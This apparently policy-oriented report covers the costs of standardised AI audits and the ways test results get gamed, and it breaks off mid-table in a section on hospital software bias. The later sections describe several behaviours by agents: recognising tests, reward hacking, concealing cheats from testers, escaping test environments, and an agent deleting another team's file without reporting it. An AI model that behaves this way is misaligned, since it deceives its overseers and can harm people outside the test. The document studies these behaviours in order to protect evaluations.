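Better data and stricter enforcement would not fix some faults in the measure itself. One is that, for scoring tools, it compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 100 top scorers, and 70 of them are men, the interview rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, and the ratio is 0.43. The published figure of 0.92 would be correct, but it would describe a cut-off that the employer never used. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring the gap at every point in the range of scores.

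The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would score almost perfectly. The cards that Buckley and colleagues propose would list accuracy beside the ratio, so readers could see that such a tool picks no better than chance.

The required ratios also leave out age and disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, which New York's ratios would not have revealed. Lawmakers could have included age, because an auditor can calculate the same ratio for older and younger applicants. Disability is harder to measure because many applicants do not disclose one. A single ratio for all disabled applicants could also hide unfair treatment of some of them, since a tool that treats deaf applicants fairly may fail blind ones.

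### Is this evidence against standard measures?

New York's experience is weaker evidence about standardised measures than it seems, because the city standardised only the calculation and let employers supply the data. It has never tried running every developer's tool on the same applicant profiles. That would have required developers to cooperate, and Wright and colleagues note that a city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere.

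The case is stronger evidence about the effects of publishing audits. The law's supporters expected applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose fairer ones, but trained students struggled to find the audits, and none of the reports they found explained the figures well enough for an applicant to act on them. Even an applicant who understands a ratio has nothing to compare it with, because employers do not have to publish one for their human recruiters. Employers also do not have to offer applicants an alternative assessment.

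Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the employers that published chose to do so, and there are no comparable figures from before the law or from employers that did not publish. One clear benefit of the common statistic was that Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors into a single dataset and find faults that no reader of one report would have noticed, such as the missing data and the impossible ratios. This took them hundreds of hours, mainly because the audits were scattered across websites in different formats, problems that a register with a standard form would have prevented.

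## How much work and money would developers save?

New York prescribed the statistic, but each employer still had to arrange its own audit. A fully shared test would remove more of that work, and Buckley and colleagues expect automated assessments and common measures to reduce the burden on industry. The saving depends on what the test replaces. A developer that would otherwise pay for a bespoke audit may save a lot, but for one that faces no audit requirement today, the test would only add an expense.

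### Which parts of the burden would a shared test remove?

An audit costs a developer more than the auditor's fee. Staff have to prepare documents and answer questions, the company may have to reveal secrets or postpone a launch, and the next customer or country may ask for the same work again. An automated test at arm's length would affect each part differently:

| Part of the burden | What the test removes | What it leaves or adds |
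|---|---|---|
| Preparing documents | Very little | Any documents the law requires anyway, plus a list of the system's inputs |
| Staff time | Meetings with auditors about the tested properties | Engineers have to connect the system to the test and explain odd results |
| Auditor's fees | Hours spent designing and running tests | Hours spent reading documents and inspecting records, plus any charge for the test |
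| Disclosure of secrets | Handing over code and training data | The assessor still sees the system's answers |
| Delay | Waiting for an auditor to become free | A possible queue for the test, and new tests after updates |
| Repetition | Separate tests for each customer | Separate tests for each country, unless countries accept each other's results |

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of its accountability report, quotes Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, on what drives costs: technical expertise, legal expertise, knowledge of the setting in which people use the system, data creation and labelling, and computing power. If a regulator builds a test once, every developer that uses it can share much of the technical work and the test data. Knowledge of the setting is harder to share, because hospitals and employers differ.

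Waiting for an audit can cost a developer more than the audit itself. France and the Netherlands have quick certification schemes for IT security products, under which certification costs about €25,000 to €40,000 and takes two to three months. If a product would earn €50,000 a month, a three-month wait costs its developer €150,000 in lost sales.

### How much does an audit cost?

Published estimates vary widely, and several come from organisations with an interest in the answer. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, told NTIA that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, whose name suggests that it favours certification, called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both could be right, because a $200,000 audit would add 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million model and 40% to the cost of a $500,000 hiring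 tool.

The most detailed figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out this work before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. They imagined a system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated that an outside assessment of it would cost €23,000:

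| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares the technical file | 150 | €32 | €4,800 |
| Assessor reviews the documents | 16 | €400 | €6,400 |
| Assessor tests the system | 19 | €400 | €7,600 |
| Assessor audits data and records | 14 | €300 | €4,200 |
| Total | 199 | | €23,000 |

The 150-hour figure is the time a manufacturer needs to complete a laptop's paperwork, and the assessor's rates come from the price lists of bodies that certify medical devices. Most experts at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff.

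Testing makes up only a third of this bill, so the developer would still pay €15,400 if a free automated test replaced all the testing. Testing's share may be higher in practice. The experts also suggested that it could cost more than the researchers assumed while AI lacked common test procedures, which a standardised measure would supply.

The larger expense is the quality management system that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The study estimated that a company of 100 people without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get a first product assessed, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. These figures come mainly from one expert in medical software at Philips, although six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop found them the most realistic. A shared test would remove almost none of this cost, since the money is spent on writing procedures, training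 staff, securing information and paying people to inspect the results. The final Act lets most developers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, so many will avoid the inspection fees.

Complying with the requirements themselves would cost another €29,277 a year for each system, or 17% of what it cost to develop. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, used these figures to estimate in 2021 that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that he had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The original study had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that companies already did some of the required work. On those assumptions, its high forecast for the same five years adds up to about €2.4 billion, excluding the cost of outside assessments.

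Mueller also estimated that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000. CEPS thinks he added the cost of the most expensive new quality management system to that of a year's maintenance, which would make this a worst case. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff objected to counting such systems because most AI companies already had one. That may be true of established manufacturers, but a start-up with its first product is much less likely to have one.

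Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would reduce an average small or medium-sized company's profits by 40%. His estimate assumes a yearly profit of €1 million and can apply only to the first year. After that, the €71,400 for maintenance would reduce profits by about 7%.

### Where do the Commission's promised savings come from?

The Commission expected its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), more than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Postponing the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, and giving somewhat larger companies the simpler rules for small ones would save €2.5 million.

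Companies would make these savings mainly by doing less work or doing it later, and governments would take over some of the work of promoting knowledge of AI. Cheaper testing would contribute little. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Lawmakers changed the proposal before adopting it. The larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029 (European Commission, 2025) covers a whole package of digital laws, including those on data and cybersecurity.

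### How much does it cost to run a test?

The computing for an automated test can be very cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that, at April 2025 prices, running the science questions of GPQA-Diamond cost 57 cents with an open Llama model and $81 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The hardest level of GAIA, which sets multi-step tasks for AI assistants, cost $15 and $1,265 respectively. Automatic grading can be cheap too. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), researchers had 17 models each judge the same 630 pairs for $340 in total.

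Developing a good test costs far more. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes attempts to make automated audits harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. One of its two main sets of experiments cost about $160,000, and earlier versions left out of the paper cost another $32,000. Judging how realistic the audits looked cost about as much as producing them. A regulator would pay most of these costs once, while building the test, rather than for each product.

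*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A regulator can therefore expect tests of ordinary products to become cheaper, but should not assume the same for the newest models.

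### When does a shared test pay for itself?

Suppose a regulator spends F on building a measure, and each test costs c and replaces an audit that costs A. Each test then saves A − c, so the savings cover F after F/(A − c) systems. If the measure costs $2 million, an audit $200,000 and a test $20,000, each test saves $180,000, and the savings cover the $2 million after 12 systems (2,000,000 ÷ 180,000 ≈ 11.1).

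How much developers save depends heavily on what the test replaces. The $200,000 figure is within the range the US Chamber of Commerce suggested. In the European study's example, a test could replace only €7,600 of the assessor's work. If the measure cost €2 million to build and each test cost €2,000, the measure would break even after 358 systems. Where the law requires no audit, A is zero and the test never saves money, although the evidence it produces may still make it worthwhile.

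Sending some systems on to a full audit makes less difference. In the earlier screening example, the regulator audited 135 of 1,000 systems after the routine tests. Those audits add an average of $27,000 per system, which raises the break-even point from 12 systems to 14.

The regulator also has to renew the test data, or developers will learn the questions. If renewal costs $500,000 a year, three systems a year would cover it. With 20 systems a year, the regulator would recover the original $2 million in about eight months. With four, it would take nine years, by which time the test would probably be obsolete. Shared measures therefore suit common products such as hiring tools much better than rare ones.

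Part of the developers' saving is a cost that moves to the public. With 20 systems a year, the bills would be:

| | Developers pay | The public pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke audits | $4.0 million | – | $4.0 million |
| Shared test, first year | $0.4 million | $2.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Shared test, each later year | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |

In the first year developers save $3.6 million, but society saves only $1.1 million. The regulator could charge for the test, as the European Medicines Agency does for its services. Fees and charges provide about 86% of that agency's budget, according to the European Commission's study. A charge of $25,000 per system would cover the yearly renewal and still save each developer $155,000 compared with an audit. The model includes only money, so it leaves out any harm from faulty systems that an audit would have caught.

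### Will AI make compliance cheap anyway?

Some legal scholars expect AI to do much more compliance work than just running tests. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that the cost of complying with most regulations will fall close to zero. Compliance staff spend much of their time reading rules, summarising documents and writing reports, tasks that language models do well. Ohm goes through the duties in the EU AI Act and argues that AI could do at least part of every one.

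However, Ohm's definition of the compliance burden covers only paperwork and the judgement that goes into it, not changes to the product. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, AI may write the report cheaply, but the developer still has to fix the tool. In the European study's example, the developer's own paperwork accounts for €4,800 of the €23,000 total, so eliminating it would save about a fifth, or more if the assessor also used AI and lowered its fee. Ohm accepts that some tasks, such as board review or public consultation, need people by definition.

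In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI tools can do the compliance work cheaply and reliably. They generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both expect AI to become able to test other AI systems, file reports and keep up with changes in the law.

Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US secretary of commerce found that a tool existed which:

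- could tell whether the law covered a model, wrongly including no more than 1% of harmless models and missing no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation;
- gave a summary that people could easily check.

The numbers are only illustrations. A clause like this would cap the cost of the evaluation for every company and give software firms a reason to build the tool. It could also help the two sides of the debate compromise, since one would get a delay and the other a commitment to regulate later.

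The main danger, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the rule takes effect too late. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, also acknowledges that an official who dislikes the law could put off the decision indefinitely. On the first problem, it argues that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous too. This is plausible for risks that grow with a model's general ability, but even a very simple program can discriminate by rejecting every older applicant.

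The 1% limit would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the regulator would have to test it on at least 299 of them and see it catch every one (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Nobody is likely to have 299 models known to help untrained people engineer pathogens. The regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, or the law might never take effect.

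*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sets out the research that fully automated compliance would need. It imagines two programs. An "Inspector" checks whether an AI system complies with the law, and a "Mechanic" repairs any fault, for example by correcting the data or retraining the model. The two repeat these steps until the system passes. To test such programs, Marino and Lane propose a benchmark of complete AI systems that human experts have labelled as compliant or not.

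Marino and Lane acknowledge several obstacles. The Inspector needs complete and current information, some of it from untrusted suppliers, and checking that information without direct access is an unsolved problem. Experts may disagree about whether a system complies, which would undermine the benchmark. Some legal requirements also have no agreed measure to automate, as the COMPL-AI team found with explainability. Marino and Lane argue for the research partly on grounds of cost, and repeat the disputed figures of 17% and €400,000.

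Small error rates also add up. If a tool checks 40 requirements and has an independent 99% chance of being right about each, it has only a 67% chance of being right about all of them. Ohm responds to people who doubt that AI is reliable enough by arguing that, if they are right, AI needs more regulation. He accepts that his prediction about costs would then be wrong.

Automated paperwork could also make an unsafe product look well managed. A company that can generate a 200-page risk assessment in minutes may never discuss the risks described in it. Lawmakers may also demand more reports once reports cost almost nothing, and Ohm warns that this could produce rules too complex for people to understand.

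Another problem is that many compliance tools are likely to run on models from the large developers that the rules are meant to control. If the same model writes a document and checks it, it may make the same mistake twice. O'Keefe and Frazier worry that a few suppliers could charge high prices, and suggest that regulators approve such tools only when several suppliers offer them. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic. This would provide an outside check, especially if the Inspector used another company's model.

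### Do fixed costs fall hardest on small firms?

A company with ten employees may need nearly the same procedures as one with 100. The European study assumed that half of most set-up costs were the same for every firm and that the rest grew with the number of staff. Its formula gives these first-year costs for a firm that has no quality management system and one product to sell:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
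|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The pattern follows from the researchers' assumption, so it is not independent evidence that small firms suffer most. The figures for the smallest firms may also be too high, because they include a full-time employee to look after the system, and a ten-person company would probably give the job to someone part-time. Still, it is hard to dispute that small firms suffer most, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated kinds of AI altogether. An evidence report for the UK government notes that an economy-wide total does not show a disproportionate effect on small firms.

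A shared test would help small firms by reducing a large fixed cost, but they would still have to pay for the quality management system. Participants in the study's workshop suggested platforms that would let small firms share that cost, and pointed to Singapore's subsidies for testing. Commenters told NTIA that governments or trade associations could help companies comply. Such help may matter more to small firms than a faster test.

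### Would accepting each other's results save more?

A developer that sells in several countries may have to prove the same thing several times. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept an assessment from the others. With the invented costs from the break-even example, a developer that sells a tool in five countries would pay:

| | Each country repeats the assessment | Countries accept one assessment |
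|---|---|---|
| Bespoke audit | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Automated test | $100,000 | $20,000 |

Automation saves more here because it cuts the cost of each assessment to a tenth, while recognition cuts the number of assessments from five to one. But this assumes that the test replaces the whole audit. If two countries each required the European study's €23,000 assessment, free automated testing would save the developer €15,200 and mutual recognition would save €23,000. The advantage of recognition grows with every further country, because it also removes the repeated paperwork and inspections that automated testing doesn't replace. Recognition saves nothing for a developer that sells in only one country, as many small firms do.

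Recognition also requires countries to trust each other's assessors. If one country's assessors are lenient, developers will go there first and use the result everywhere else. Countries can reduce this risk by accepting each other's measurements but reaching their own verdicts, as in Buckley and colleagues' scheme. Buckley and colleagues point to XBRL, a format for company accounts that allows national variations within a common structure.

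Researchers have started to share results in a similar way. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format and a repository with about 230,000 results, each for one model on one benchmark. It estimates, using deliberately low assumptions, that repeating all the tests with automatic grading would take about 44 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A regulator would also need to know who ran each test and whether anyone had checked the result.

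Developers could avoid some repeated testing without any agreement between governments. If a hiring tool has 2,000 customers, its developer could test it once on standard applicant profiles and give every customer the result. Each employer would still have to check the tool on its own applicants.

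## How can test results be gamed, and what protects them?

Sharing one test among many developers makes it cheap, but it also gives all of them a reason to target the score. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

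Preparing for a test can improve the product, as when many carmakers responded to new crash tests by building stronger cars. But a score becomes misleading when a developer can raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure. An AI developer can do this by training on the test items, by submitting many versions and publishing the best score, or by building a special version for the test. A model may also behave differently because it detects the test, even if nobody intended that.

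### Test items in the training data

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train language models on text from the web and many benchmarks are on the web too. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much it can help. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways. One version's training data included six complete benchmarks, each repeated three times:

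| Training data | Average score on the six benchmarks | Score on Minerva Math, one of the six |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| 13,735 examples, including the test items | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 37.5% |

The contaminated version beat the first version by nearly 11 points on average, despite having slightly less training data. On two of the six benchmarks, it also beat the version trained on almost 90 times as much data. A buyer who looked only at Minerva Math would probably have chosen the wrong model. Accidental leaks are usually smaller, since few developers would unknowingly train on whole benchmarks three times over.

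Contamination also distorts comparisons between models because it doesn't raise every score equally. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) found that models differ substantially in how strongly their scores respond to cues that may come from contamination. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones that specialists wrote in private. If so, most of the useful information left in an old benchmark may come from its few hard, unseen questions.

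An assessor can rarely prove contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Certain commercial models could still guess the hidden options, a sign that they may have seen the questions before. But the paper cites a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method works consistently across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. A regulator should therefore not penalise a developer on the result of a detection tool alone.

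Developers know their own training data best, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) found that disclosure is very uneven. The paper distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination, and none of the documents it examined addressed all five. Its more detailed counts are less reliable because two outside coders often disagreed when applying its categories to the documents.

### The best of many submissions

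Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Software turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies privately tested several unreleased models there and could choose to publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 models this way, and Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4.

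To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted one small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and then 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two scores. They then submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in their own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models in the ranking.

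LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly pointed out that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was due to chance. But a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from chance. If a company submitted 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

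LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would fade to zero as new visitors voted. The two estimates are compatible because more votes make each score more precise. LMArena also argued that private tests benefit users by helping companies find their best model. That is a fair defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify publishing a score that is high partly because the company picked a lucky result.

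Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden versions a developer would have to test before chance could explain a published lead. The number is higher when the versions are alike, because they make mostly the same mistakes and each extra one adds less chance of a lucky score. In their examples, 27 related versions distorted a comparison as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would. They also examined 394 leads of one model over the next in a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even assuming nobody had tested hidden versions, only three leads were large enough to rule out chance. An AI register that ranked products by score would probably have the same problem, and could avoid it by grouping products whose scores are too close to separate.

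Repeated entries can do even more damage when the entrant sees every score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that on a test with 1,000 items, an entrant could raise its score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions without any skill at the task.

### A special version for the test

A developer can also submit a different version of its model from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that the result may have come from a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", that users did not have.

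Volkswagen gamed the official US emissions test from the 2009 model year by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told the company that in ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

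The laboratory test was a good standardised measure in most respects. Every car followed the same speed pattern on the same kind of rollers, so regulators could compare the results. But this uniformity made the test easy for software to recognise. Keeping the questions confidential would not solve the same problem in AI assessments if the assessor's account, timing or format revealed that a test was under way.

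### A model that recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that changed how cars ran during emissions tests, but a language model can learn to do something similar in training without anyone planning it, because test conversations often look artificial. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

Buckley and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic said that in about 13% of the conversations in one automated safety audit, the model remarked that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of the model's internal signals that a scenario was fake, it behaved worse in some tests, so its good results depended partly on recognising the test.

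The 13% covers only what the model wrote. A case study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cited by Buckley and colleagues as an example of realistic testing, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, mentioned being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5. But when the testers asked, both models could tell test scenarios from real use. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore be no worse at recognising them.

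How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the test. A model that recognises a science exam will usually still answer as well as it can. If the test checks whether the model deceives users or helps criminals, recognition could make the result look much better than the model's everyday behaviour. A simple credit-scoring formula can't recognise a test unless its developer builds in that ability, as Volkswagen did with the emissions software in its diesel cars.

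### When scoring software counts cheating as success

Automated assessments have a further weakness when they test agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The scoring software usually checks only the end result, so it may pass an agent that took a forbidden shortcut. Testers call such shortcuts cheating or "reward hacking", though they don't necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive anyone.

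CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, searched its own test records in 2025 and found that some agents had cheated, either by looking up answers online or by satisfying the scoring software without doing the task. In one test, agents had to use a particular security flaw to make a server stop responding. Some brought the server down by a cruder method, and the software recorded a pass. In a set of 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with changes that would not have worked as real repairs. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though failed attempts were much more common.

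A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found far more cheating than CAISI did. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security firm Dreadnode. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. These results show that an automatic score can be badly wrong, but they don't show how fast cheating has grown, because CAISI tested older models.

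AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When asked, the models often failed to report what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating can also endanger people outside the test. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports.

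Agents that work in teams can learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would count if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. An assessor who wants to know how one agent behaves should therefore keep it from seeing the others' submissions.

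### How much do models differ?

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests that it writes and runs itself. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

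These are some of the results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models, from InternetUA:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
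| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the first two models, at 0.8% and 1.1%, means little, since it would take about 8,000 independent runs of each to show a real difference. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't judge a model by its developer's name.

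The spread also affects every other automatic score. If two agents both pass 60% of tasks but one often cheats, their abilities may be very different. A register could print the cheating rate beside the pass rate. A low cheating rate is still not conclusive, because an agent that recognises a test of honesty may cheat less there than at work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to check the scenarios.

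### What do the protections cost, and what do they leave open?

Fresh questions are the best protection against memorised answers, and a regulator can tell when it needs them by comparing scores on public and confidential questions. Because fresh questions are expensive to write, a cheaper check is to reword or alter existing ones. If the score drops sharply, the model may have memorised the originals. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* recommends that developers run this check before they release a new version. Even fresh questions don't stop an agent from looking up answers during the test or a developer from submitting a special version, and *Benchmark Contamination* concludes that a private test set deals with only one of the five kinds of contamination it describes.

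**Limits on submissions** cost the regulator almost nothing. Singh and colleagues suggest that each company test at most three versions at a time and that the site permanently publish every score. Developers would lose some useful feedback and may be reluctant to test early versions if poor results become public. They could also still run a similar test privately to choose between versions. A regulator can remove the effect of luck by retesting the chosen version on new items and publishing only the second score.

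Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

**Testing the deployed version** directly guards against companies submitting a special version for the test. When a company wants a score published before a model's release, Arena requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical. It removes the model from the ranking if they differ, or if the company withdraws access within 30 days. A regulator could easily adopt this rule, but the company would be vouching for itself, so someone else has to compare the two versions. The developer may also change the product soon after the comparison.

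**Spot checks after release** can catch such changes. Suppose a hiring tool scored 90% on 1,000 items in the official test, but the version on sale would score 80%. If an assessor bought access as an ordinary customer and asked 200 similar questions, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points, so the assessor would usually detect the gap. Smaller gaps need many more questions. If the tool discriminates only against a small group, or fails once in 10,000 cases, a quick check will almost certainly miss the problem. The assessor also has to keep buying access and preparing questions for as long as the product is on sale.

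**Realistic test conditions** make a test harder to recognise. Buckley and colleagues recommend that assessments imitate how the public really uses a system. This can be expensive; the experiments on more realistic audits cost $160,000. Test cases are best modelled on real conversations, but these contain private information. A realistic test is also harder to standardise, and it becomes more familiar the more often assessors reuse it.

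Realism can also conflict with other protections. CAISI gave agents internet access so they could install the software they needed, as a programmer would, and some used it to look up answers. Cutting off the internet would prevent this but make the test less like real work.

**Publishing how often a model said it was in a test** takes little work, because software can search the records. Buckley and colleagues propose reporting this frequency as a separate measure. It would be more useful if the regulator also split the test results by whether the model said this. Suppose a model said it was in a test in 600 of 1,000 conversations and misbehaved in six of them (1%), but misbehaved in 20 of the other 400 (5%). The overall rate of 2.6% would probably understate how often the model misbehaves in real use. The split isn't a perfect guide to real use, because the conversations the model recognised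 as tests may have differed in other ways. It also misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so, and a developer could train the model to stop mentioning tests.

Assessors also have to stop cheated tasks from counting as passes. AISI reads the records of its published capability tests by hand, with help from monitoring software, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated its results. Manual review slows the work, and may become harder if models get better at hiding what they did. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a less laborious method, which plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. But this method can directly count only the use of planted shortcuts.

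Telling agents not to cheat takes even less effort, but it only partly works. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

### Would fear of exposure be enough?

Buckley and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure will discourage developers from manipulating their results, because a scandal could damage their share price and market position. They cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a parallel. The company's shares lost about a third of their value within days, and fines, settlements and repairs have cost it more than €30 billion.

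Volkswagen's case is evidence that exposure punishes cheating, but weaker evidence that it deters cheating. The company faced the risk of exposure from the start and still sold the cars for about six years. Large losses do little to deter people who don't expect to be caught, or who expect to have left the company by then.

Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered Volkswagen's fraud, which the official test had missed, after they put portable instruments in diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. They weren't looking for fraud, and the group that commissioned the work had expected American diesels to be clean. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the truth only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. Regular road tests could have caught the fraud much sooner. The European Union has required them for new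 types of car since 2017.

People may detect gaming faster in AI, because anyone can question a public chatbot without special equipment. Users noticed the mismatch with Maverick almost at once. But a job applicant can't compare a hiring tool's test score with its decisions, because each applicant sees only one decision.

Evidence of gaming also disappears more easily with AI. Volkswagen's software was still in the cars when investigators looked for it, but a developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight. A regulator could require developers to keep a copy of every version they submit for testing, which would cost little more than storage. These copies would help to expose a version made specially for the test, but the threat of exposure can't prevent gaming that a model learned in training without its developer's knowledge.

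## What does a bespoke audit find that a standard test misses?

A test that nobody games can still pass a harmful system if it measures the wrong thing. In the best-known example, American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted medical costs accurately, which was what its industry tested, but it understated how ill Black patients were.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

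Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

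The software used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but they were not equally ill:

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
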